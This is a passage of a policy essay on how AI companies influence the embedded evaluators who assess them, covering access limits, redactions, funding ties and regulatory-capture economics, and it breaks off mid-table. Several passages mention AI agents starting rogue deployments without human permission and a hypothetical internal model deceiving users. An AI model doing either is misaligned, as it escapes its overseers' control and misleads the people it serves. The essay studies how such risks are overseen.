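The rules on talking to staff are stricter. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none had access to Slack, the staff messaging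 system.

Apollo also can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, for example, Apollo could look for proof in the system's records. If it had no access to them and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish the engineer's account.

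There is a reasonable case for such a rule, since employees misremember things, repeat rumours and speak loosely, and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. But some faults, especially those in a company's culture, leave little trace in the records. Having to involve OpenAI also makes it hard for an employee to raise a concern discreetly, and that employee may know about a problem that no evaluator would think to look for.

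OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. OpenAI's pilots are short. Transluce will have six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027, and Apollo will have four months. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

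In September, Apollo argued that evaluators need as much access as an employee has. In November it accepted much less, probably because limited access was better than none. It did obtain the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency".

### What readers get to see

Anthropic's power over METR's publications has changed quickly. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's account of the risks from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. The terms of the review allowed Anthropic to remove any passage or stop publication, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

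The terms of the embedded work are better for METR. Anthropic can't veto its findings and can require redactions only within categories the two agreed on in advance. Yet far more was missing from the first big report under this closer relationship. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

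The number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's control. The misalignment review relied on a single document and was fairly brief, so it contained few secrets. For the November report, METR saw extensive private data and had much more to say that Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors. An evaluator with deeper access may reach better-informed conclusions but be able to show readers a smaller share of its reasons.

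Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. There is a safety argument for this as well as a commercial one, since a detailed account of how Anthropic accelerates its research might help rivals do the same, and many people who worry about AI think the race is already too fast. But nearly all good evidence about the speed of AI research could help a competitor, so the same reason could justify removing most of what an outsider would need to check METR's work. Anthropic also decides whether a passage falls within an agreed category, which gives it some discretion even under fixed rules.

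METR could state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. The redactions make it hard to get a second opinion on this kind of evidence, for which one would be most useful.

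OpenAI's terms have a similar weakness. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is valuable in principle, but embarrassing facts about a company's internal systems are often confidential too. OpenAI could therefore give a legitimate reason for almost any such request, and an outsider would have trouble proving that it had another motive.

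Transluce faces a more definite restriction, which bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users twice as often as any released model, the foundation's committee would learn this, but the public report could discuss only the released models. Transluce could still disclose that restrictions had significantly affected its conclusions. The argument for embedding evaluators was largely that they could examine models before release, so the rule hides some of the results that outsiders most wanted.

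OpenAI also wants companies to have time to fix problems before evaluators publish their findings, according to Constantin. This is common practice with security flaws, and it prevents criminals from using a report to exploit them. But when a finding is about careless management, a delay protects the company's reputation more than it protects the public. A good report would describe the fault as the evaluator found it, even if the company has since fixed it.

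Evaluators' comments can also improve a company's own reports before publication. An earlier draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 23 problems, six of them significant. The published version listed 12, three of them significant. METR explains that Anthropic had revised its report to address many of the objections. A list of problems could equally shrink because the evaluator had become more lenient, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened. METR published the earlier count, so readers at least know that the list shrank.

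Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions on that occasion too. METR compared the full and redacted versions of the report, found the cuts small and marked in the text, and agreed with the reasons for them. It also got Anthropic to publish more about the differences between its models. An evaluator who has read both versions can tell the public whether the missing parts matter, which is a reasonable substitute when the company can't safely publish everything.

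### A quiet way out

METR, itself an evaluator, gives the clearest account of how a company's goodwill affects an evaluator. In February and March 2026 it assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR wrote each company a private report, and wrote a public one after the companies approved what confidential information it could disclose.

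METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which appeared in May, concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them very hard to stop. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small edits in response, but the companies had no right to approve the report. This improved on some earlier arrangements, which required METR to submit reports for approval.

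But METR had let each company withdraw silently at any time before the company approved the use of its private information. Readers therefore can't know whether any company besides the four in the report joined and then left.

Letting companies leave without telling the public could badly distort the results of a larger exercise. If ten companies took part and three had serious weaknesses, two of those three might leave after reading their private reports. The public report would cover eight companies, one of them with serious weaknesses, so the problem rate would appear to be 13% instead of 30%, even if every statement in the report were true. If the evaluator were required to disclose that two companies had left, even without naming them, readers would know to be more careful.

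METR says that it needs good working relationships with the companies and that this affected its decisions. This need was one reason it offered the silent exit, and it also made METR slower to object to redactions. The companies could redact any private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

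Any careful author would leave out a weak and irrelevant claim. Readers lost more when METR avoided comparing companies, since a customer, regulator or employee might reasonably want to know which one was the safest. METR stands by its conclusions and says future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure. Volunteering these details is a sign of honesty, but an honest evaluator can still adapt its work to what its hosts will accept.

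METR has also publicly criticised labs that give it access. In early 2026, its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Eight months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than it had ever had, so at least one critical review did not end the relationship.

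METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. These criticisms are strong evidence that METR doesn't simply say what Anthropic wants to hear. They don't show what would happen if METR told the public that a very profitable model was too dangerous to use.

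### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also influence evaluators through the employees who deal with them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026). It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his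 job.

Both accounts could be partly right. Someone whose job is to inform an evaluator may still share things the company has not authorised, and a company may enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the rules, the messages to METR and OpenAI's record of handling similar breaches. The dismissals alone do not prove that OpenAI punished people for helping an evaluator.

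Employees who saw a colleague lose a job after a dispute about contact with METR may answer an evaluator's questions more cautiously, whatever OpenAI intended. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Korbak later wrote on X that embedded evaluation would work only if evaluators got employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

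### Who pays

Evaluators differ in what they accept from AI companies. METR accepts no cash from them for its evaluations, according to Gyges, but it accepts free use of their models for research. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI will supply computing power, equipment and desks. Accenture will take payment from the company it evaluates.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) cites Accenture's experience of how businesses and governments use AI as the reason for choosing it. Spread evenly, the investment is at least $200 million a year from each company, which could pay for far more people than the specialist non-profits employ.

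Anthropic and Accenture were already close. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Faculty reported a serious fault in Claude, it would be criticising a product that its parent company uses heavily and helps clients adopt.

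This is in tension with Anthropic's own rule that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture, though, has annual revenue of around $70 billion and could survive losing Anthropic's business more easily than a small evaluator could survive losing its main subject. Its clients would also be angry if it hid a fault that later hurt them. But the people running the joint business group have more at stake than Accenture as a whole, so Faculty's independence depends largely on whether they have any say over its findings or its staff's careers.

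Anthropic acknowledges the problem and says pooled or government funding would be better, but that it is paying directly because neither exists yet. That is a fair reason to begin with direct payment, but it doesn't explain why the first firm it pays should have such large commercial ties to Anthropic.

Free use of models is a smaller concern. Gyges points out that companies sell this access and that METR's share could be worth millions of dollars, but is confident that METR would never resell it. An evaluator can hardly test a model without using it, so some free use comes with the job. The evaluator would have a stronger reason to please a company if it also relied on free use for unrelated research.

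### Friends, funders and ideology

Gyges objects most strongly to METR's personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

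Gyges also traces financial connections between METR and Anthropic's investors. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the research organisation from which METR emerged. METR appears to have mostly ended that direct tie, but it received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving funded. Gyges suspects the parties expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

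The shared workplace and friendships seem a more direct concern than funding, because they affect the people doing the assessments. A friend at the next desk will learn what an evaluator wrote, which a distant funder may never do. Disclosure helps readers judge the risk, but they can't tell from METR's general statement whether the six people working at Anthropic have close friends there.

Gyges makes two further objections that don't depend on anyone's friendships. The first is that METR is small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. If that figure is still right, the six at Anthropic are roughly a sixth of METR's staff, and METR has also agreed to work at OpenAI. The second is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Publication rights don't solve either problem, since a small team can overlook things and an evaluator can't report on a company that no longer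 lets it in.

Other critics worry about evaluators' ideology. Curi reports for Axios that the people uneasy about evaluators' ties to effective altruism include White House officials. An evaluator who shares that outlook might exaggerate a risk or favour stricter policies than the evidence supports. Gyges fears the opposite, that such an evaluator will be too gentle with Anthropic. Both criticisms concern the same small social circle, whose members can be very worried about AI and also have friends who build it.

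A company can't solve every problem by choosing a different evaluator. Accenture has fewer ties to effective altruism but much larger commercial ties to Anthropic. A university team might have neither, but it could lack experience with the most advanced models. The field is so small that banning every kind of connection would leave too few qualified people. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that reviewers need both access and expertise suited to the systems they assess.

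A lab could reduce the problem by having two evaluators with different funders, friends and opinions examine the same model and publish separately. Agreement between them would be stronger evidence than either report alone. OpenAI has chosen four organisations but given them mostly different tasks, so it gets a wider range of skills but few direct checks on any one evaluator's judgement. Even if the tasks overlapped, a company that chose every evaluator could still leave out the perspective it liked least.

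### Bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators with bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US federal agency, stations examiners at the largest national banks. Like METR's team at Anthropic, these examiners spend long periods inside the company, see private records and get to know the staff.

But the agency, not the bank, hires the examiners, decides where they work and moves them when it wants to. A bank can complain about an examiner but can't remove one. Federal law also entitles examiners to look into all of a bank's affairs, while METR sees what Anthropic has agreed to show it.

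The agency can make a bank act on what its examiners find by fining it, ordering it to stop a practice or removing its executives. Gyges exaggerates slightly in writing that bank regulators send people to prison, since only prosecutors and courts can do that. METR can advise Anthropic and publish its conclusions, but it cannot delay a model or force Anthropic to fix it.

METR's one advantage over bank examiners is that it writes for the public. Examination reports are confidential by law, so a bank's customers can't normally read them. Examiners can work in secret because their agency has other ways to enforce its findings. METR relies mainly on publication to put pressure on a company, so Anthropic weakens that pressure when it redacts METR's evidence.

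The banks' fees pay for most of the agency's work, but they don't give any bank the right to pick its examiner. An AI company could likewise pay into a fund and let somebody else choose the evaluators. A bank can still sometimes get a different supervisor by changing the type of licence it holds, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007, but that is a much bigger step than an AI company declining to invite an evaluator back.

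Examiners with legal powers can also fail to use them. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to make it fix them quickly. Overseers have one less reason to be lenient when the company doesn't choose them, but they may still fail to act.

Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If governments provided only money, Anthropic could still choose METR or Accenture as evaluators and end their work. For an evaluator to have the same position as a bank examiner, someone other than Anthropic would also have to appoint it, and it would need a legal right to stay.

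## Why might an overseer go easy on the company that chose it?

An AI company can choose not to invite back an evaluator who writes a harsh report, whereas a bank can't remove an examiner for doing the same. Economists have studied this kind of dependence for decades, mostly in work on governments and the industries they regulate.

Much of that work belongs to *public choice theory*, which applies the methods of economics to politics. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out its principles in 1962. Public choice theorists treat officials, voters and organisations as having interests of their own, such as a career, a budget, a circle of friends or a cause they believe in, and try to work out how they will behave under a given set of rules. They assume that a regulator is about as self-interested as a shopkeeper, without assuming that officials are wicked.

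### What industries want from their regulators

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He was disputing the idea that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. The state can compel people, which no company can do, and an industry can use that power to keep out competitors. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new long-distance carriers since its creation in 1938.

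Stigler thought voters put up with regulation that favors an industry because each of them has so little at stake. He estimated that limits on oil imports cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 a person, too little to give many people a reason to study oil policy, but the limits were worth a great deal to a few refiners.

Stigler's main statistical evidence came from state limits on the size and weight of trucks. Every state had such limits by the early 1930s, and railways wanted them to be strict because trucks were taking their business. He found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, since trucks competed less well on long hauls. Together these three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks and about a quarter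 for six-wheeled ones.

The finding about roads is weak evidence, since an honest highway engineer would also keep heavy trucks off bad roads. The rules in Texas and Louisiana are harder to defend. They let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

AI evaluation has a similar imbalance. A company may gain a lot from a mild report, while each user loses only a little and will probably never complain to the evaluator. But evaluators can't keep a company's rivals out of the market, which is what Stigler's industries wanted most. They might be able to if governments made their approval compulsory. The largest developers might then favour tests that are too expensive for a new company, so even a very strict evaluator could be serving their interests.

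Stigler's article became the standard reference on regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in it. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket praises the article but lists overclaiming first among its weaknesses. The main example it gives is Stigler's sentence about who benefits from regulation.

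### How a supervisor and a worker can collude

Stigler explains why an industry would want a friendly regulator. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (a working paper published in a journal the next year), explains how that friendliness can make supervision useless. In his model, a principal wants an agent to do good work but can't observe it, so a supervisor observes it and reports to the principal. In one of his examples, a worker makes parts and an engineer checks a sample for faults. If the firm pays the engineer a fixed salary and the worker can offer nothing in return for a good report, the engineer has no reason to lie.

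Suppose the firm cuts the worker's pay by $1,000 whenever the engineer reports a bad sample, and the engineer earns nothing from the report. Both are better off if the engineer reports a bad sample as good in return for a favour worth $400. In Tirole's simplest case, where the firm can check only that the parts arrived, the reports become worthless and the firm would do better not to hire an engineer. If the firm later sees evidence of the true quality, such as customers' complaints, it can recover some of the information by tying the engineer's pay to that evidence.

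The favours are seldom money, because a bribe leaves evidence. Workers can spare a foreman the embarrassment of a strike, or a defence contractor can hire the official who used to oversee it and cite the official's talent as the reason, which may be true. Affection and respect also count as favours. Nobody writes these bargains down, and they last because the two sides expect to deal with each other again. So although a long relationship helps a supervisor understand the work, it also makes collusion easier. Tirole thought this helped to explain why large organisations move their managers around and hire outside consultants.

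He gave a similar explanation for bureaucracy. A supervisor who must apply a rule to the letter cannot sell favours. The drawback is that the supervisor must apply the rule even in cases where they agree it makes no sense.

In AI evaluation, the public is the principal, the company is the agent and the evaluator is the supervisor. The public is in a weaker position than the principal in Tirole's firm, because here the agent usually chooses the supervisor. The company can also reward a mild report openly. Inviting an evaluator back is normal, and nobody can tell from the invitation whether the company is rewarding good work or leniency.

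Collusion may not benefit the people who collude, because others expect it. In Tirole's model, the principal anticipates collusion and sets everyone's pay accordingly. Similarly, readers who think evaluators are lenient will discount all favourable reports, including the honest ones. A company with a safe model therefore has a selfish reason to want an evaluator it can't control.

### Suspicion and proof

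None of this shows that any particular overseer is captured. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that scholars and journalists see capture nearly everywhere but rarely prove it. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to get the new Interstate Commerce Commission abolished. Olney wrote that the commission's supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and that it would increasingly take the railways' view. The letter shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted capture, though writers have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture.

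Carpenter and Moss set three conditions for a finding of capture. The accuser must say what the public interest requires, in a form that could be proved wrong. The accuser must also show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately caused a good part of that shift. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest to meeting it, but they find the proof incomplete even there.

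By this standard, nobody has shown that a company has captured an AI evaluator. METR has admitted that its need for good relations made it slower to object to redactions. This is evidence of a shift, but not evidence that a company set out to cause one.

Requiring intent makes sense when accusing someone of capture, but it is too strict when designing a system of oversight. An evaluator may soften a draft without any request from the company, because a friend will read it or because staff are looking forward to the next project. In *Preventing Economists' Capture*, Zingales (2014) argues that capture is so common because it results from ordinary economic incentives, and that it would be easier to fight if it came only from illegal behaviour.

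Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under *weak capture*, an industry makes regulation less useful, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under *strong capture*, the public would be better off without the regulation, or with a completely new agency and policy. In the book's conclusion, they suspect strong capture is far less common.

A slightly timid evaluator that finds eight of a model's ten faults and reports seven is still useful. But a mild report can do more harm than none if it leads a hospital to rely on a model that it would otherwise have tested itself.

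### When the next contract depends on this one

Two separate mechanisms can make published reports too favourable. In the first, the evaluator wants the company to renew its work and therefore *shades* a report, which means describing a risk as smaller than it believes the risk to be. Let $r_f$ be the chance of renewal after a favourable report and $r_a$ the chance after an adverse one. Let $V$ be the value of the future work, $d$ the chance that somebody detects the shading, and $P$ the penalty if they do. Shading pays when

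$$(r_f - r_a)\,V > d\,P$$

Suppose the company renews the evaluator's contract 90% of the time after a favourable report and 50% of the time after an adverse one, and the future work is worth $2 million to the evaluator. Shading an adverse report into a favourable one then brings an expected gain of 0.4 × $2 million, or $0.8 million. If the chance of detection is 10% and the penalty is $5 million, the expected cost is $0.5 million. An evaluator that cared only about money would shade the report, for an expected net gain of $0.3 million.

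| Case | Expected gain from shading | Expected penalty | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $0.8 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Chance of detection rises to 20% | $0.8 million | $1 million | No |
| Renewal after an adverse report rises to 70% | $0.4 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Future work is worth $4 million | $1.6 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Renewal doesn't depend on the report | $0 | $0.5 million | No |

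With the other figures unchanged, shading is no longer profitable once the chance of detection passes 16%. These numbers are invented, and most evaluators care about things other than money. But an evaluator that takes no fee still has a *V*, because access to unreleased models is valuable for its research, its reputation and its hopes of making AI safer. A sincere evaluator could reason that softening one paragraph is justified if it helps keep that access.

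The company doesn't have to threaten anyone, because the evaluator responds to the gap it *believes* exists between $r_f$ and $r_a$. If the evaluator expects a harsh report to hurt its chances of renewal, it will soften its reports even when the company would happily renew. The company can narrow the gap by inviting critics back, as Anthropic did with METR, or by committing to a fixed term in advance. Brundage and colleagues also warn of pressure from the press. If candid reports lead to bad headlines, companies have a reason to hide problems and evaluators have a reason to soften their conclusions.

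Shading may not be a conscious decision either. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, heavier penalties will deter less than the formula implies, because people who believe their own mild conclusions don't expect to be caught.

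Renewal can make reports milder over time even if every evaluator ignores the incentive and writes what they think. For example, a company might start with equal numbers of naturally lenient evaluators, who give favourable reports 80% of the time, and strict ones, who do so 40% of the time. At the renewal rates above, a lenient evaluator has an 82% chance of keeping the work after each report and a strict one has a 66% chance. After five reports, about 37% of the lenient evaluators and 13% of the strict ones remain, so about three-quarters of those remaining are lenient.

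### When the company can pick the report

The second mechanism is shopping, in which a company gets several opinions and publishes the one it likes best. Suppose three honest evaluators each give a model a risk score that is right on average, with independent errors drawn from the same normal distribution. If the company publishes the lowest score, that score will understate the risk by about 0.85 standard deviations on average.

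| Evaluators consulted | Average understatement if only the lowest score appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

If a model's true risk is 60 and evaluators' scores have a standard deviation of 10, a company that publishes the lowest of three scores would report about 51.5 on average. If customers treat anything under 50 as safe, a single evaluator would wrongly pass the model 16% of the time. Choosing among three would let the company publish a passing score 40% of the time without anyone lying about the model.

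The bias is smaller if the evaluators tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the understatement with three evaluators falls to about 0.6 standard deviations. Shopping therefore works best when evaluators use very different methods, but such a group would also give the most informative average. The average of all three independent scores has no bias, and its error is 58% as large as a single score's.

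The two mechanisms need different remedies. Guaranteeing an evaluator's renewal removes a reason to soften a report, but the company can still withhold reports. Publishing every report makes it pointless to shop around for a favorable evaluation, but may put more pressure on an evaluator that wants to keep its client. Requiring companies to disclose how many evaluations they started would help even if some results stayed private, because readers could allow for the missing ones.

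Before any work begins, a company can also choose an evaluator known for mild reports. It then needs only one report, so counting its evaluations would reveal nothing unusual.

### A trial with 473 factories

The best evidence on what happens when companies lose the power to choose their auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures water and air pollution, and sends the results to the state's pollution control board.

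The system already had safeguards. The board recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 factories a year and could remove auditors who cheated. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. Yet the regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

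Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of them to the new rules for two years and left the others under the old ones. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
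3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely they matched the engineers. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees for each audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the engineers also made surprise visits to factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit for airborne dust, with 73% of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found that 59% of the factories exceeded the limit and only 19% fell in that range. They also recorded more very clean factories than the auditors did, probably because some auditors found it cheaper to invent a reading just under the limit than to take a real measurement.

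Under the old system, about 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a factory under the new rules than at one under the old rules. So at least part of the improvement came from changing the terms auditors worked on, as the renewal formula predicts, rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Because auditors were assigned at random, a favourable report couldn't win them more work from the factory, so the gap between the two renewal rates disappeared. The surprise visits raised the chance of detection, and the better fee gave auditors more to lose.

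About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also emitting 0.21 standard deviations less pollution on average than the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

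Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The board's penalties explain this pattern, because a factory only slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report. When the board's own inspectors found a factory at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the board's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities. For factories less than 50% over the limit, the figure was under 10%.

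### Which part did the work?

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the reform contributed, because every factory in the new system got all the parts together. With only 473 factories, testing each part in a separate group would not have produced meaningful results.

They also doubt that the parts would work alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with surprise checks and payment from a central fund. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. Without checks, auditors could easily pocket a higher fee or share it with the factory.

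The bonus for accuracy may have had an effect. When it began in the second year, the pollution auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old system, after Duflo and colleagues allowed for the trend in each group. But they did not randomise the bonus, so some other change at the same time may explain the rise. They also found tentative signs that a recent surprise check made auditors more accurate at factories under the old system, where checks had been unknown.

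The Gujarat trial is therefore strong evidence for the package as a whole, but weak evidence for any one part of it, such as random assignment or the central fund. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues raise the possibility that the engineers might have started to collude with the auditors if it had gone on longer.

### Credit ratings and company accounts

Finance has much more experience with overseers whose clients choose them, but fewer experiments. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The company or bank that issues a bond usually pays the agency to rate it, so the agency's customer wants a high rating.

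Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies that compare ratings made under different incentives. In one, Strobl and Xia compared the same companies' ratings from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. A simple difference in method would not easily explain this pattern, but companies that buy more ratings may also differ in other ways.

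Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one credit rating agency. Both assessed collateralised debt obligations, securities that bundle many debts together and that lost enormous sums in the 2008 financial crisis. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the size of the difference between their assessments helped predict later downgrades. The agency apparently had the skill to judge these securities better than its official ratings suggested.

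Issuers could also shop for ratings by asking several agencies for a preliminary opinion and paying only the one whose rating they used. In 2008 the agencies agreed with Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, to charge for their work upfront. Upfront payment weakens an agency's reason to please the issuer, because the agency gets paid even if the issuer doesn't like the result. But an issuer with enough money can still pay three agencies and use only one of the ratings.

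The most discussed remedy in financial auditing is rotation, which forces a company to change its auditor after some years. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission recommended it to Congress before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the main US response to the Enron accounting scandal. Congress did not adopt it, though the act requires the partner in charge of an audit to step down after five years. The European Union now generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions.

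Research on auditor rotation is mixed. Some studies link long relationships with a client to better accounts, and others link them to a reluctance to warn that the client may fail. Both findings are plausible, because an auditor that has to leave next year has little future work to lose, but its replacement knows much less about the business. New auditors tend to miss things while they learn, so a company with something to hide might welcome a new one every few years.

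Rotation rules such as Gujarat's three-year limit make an auditor less dependent on any single client. But an auditor that must leave one factory still has to find another, whose owners also want a mild report. Rotation would do more if someone other than the client chose the replacement auditor.

### How far reputation can help

The main argument against this pessimism is that a dishonest overseer risks its reputation. A report helps a company only if readers believe it, so an evaluator caught shading one could lose its funders, staff and other clients. Those losses would make *P*, the penalty in the formula, much larger. If the penalty in the example were $20 million instead of $5 million, shading would stop being profitable once the chance of detection passed 4%.

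Even in Gujarat's corrupt audit market, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They also think reputation works better when a few large firms dominate a market. AI evaluation has only a handful of well-known organisations, and experts read their reports closely.

But readers want an evaluator known for being strict, while a company may prefer one known for being reasonable. Which reputation brings in more work depends on who chooses the evaluator. If large customers refused to buy a model without a report from an evaluator they trusted, companies would have to hire strict evaluators. At present, companies make most of these choices, and few customers make such demands.

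Large firms with a lot to lose have also gone easy on clients. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five biggest accounting firms when it approved Enron's misleading accounts, and the scandal destroyed it. Enron had paid it about $52 million in 2000, a tiny part of Andersen's worldwide revenue but a large sum for the partners who handled the account. The few people under pressure to please a client may give in, even though the damage to the firm's reputation hurts everyone in it.

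Leniency also damages an overseer's reputation only if people find out about it. Investigators read Enron's accounts after the company went bankrupt. A lenient AI evaluator could keep an excellent reputation for much longer, since serious failures are rare and some may never be discovered.

### From factories to language models

AI evaluators have an incentive to go easy, as Gujarat's auditors did, because the company under review chooses them, can decline to use them again, and influences what the public reads. Most evaluators are probably far more honest than the auditors who invented dust readings, and many joined the field because they worry about AI. But Gujarat's audit firms changed their reports when their terms changed, so relying on character alone would be rash.

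The Gujarat reform is harder to apply to AI evaluation than the diagnosis behind it. The table matches each of the reform's four parts with its nearest equivalent there.

| Part of the reform | Equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A draw from a list of qualified evaluators | The list is short, and a company can refuse to take part |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | Payment that doesn't pass through the company | The company still controls access, which may matter more than money |
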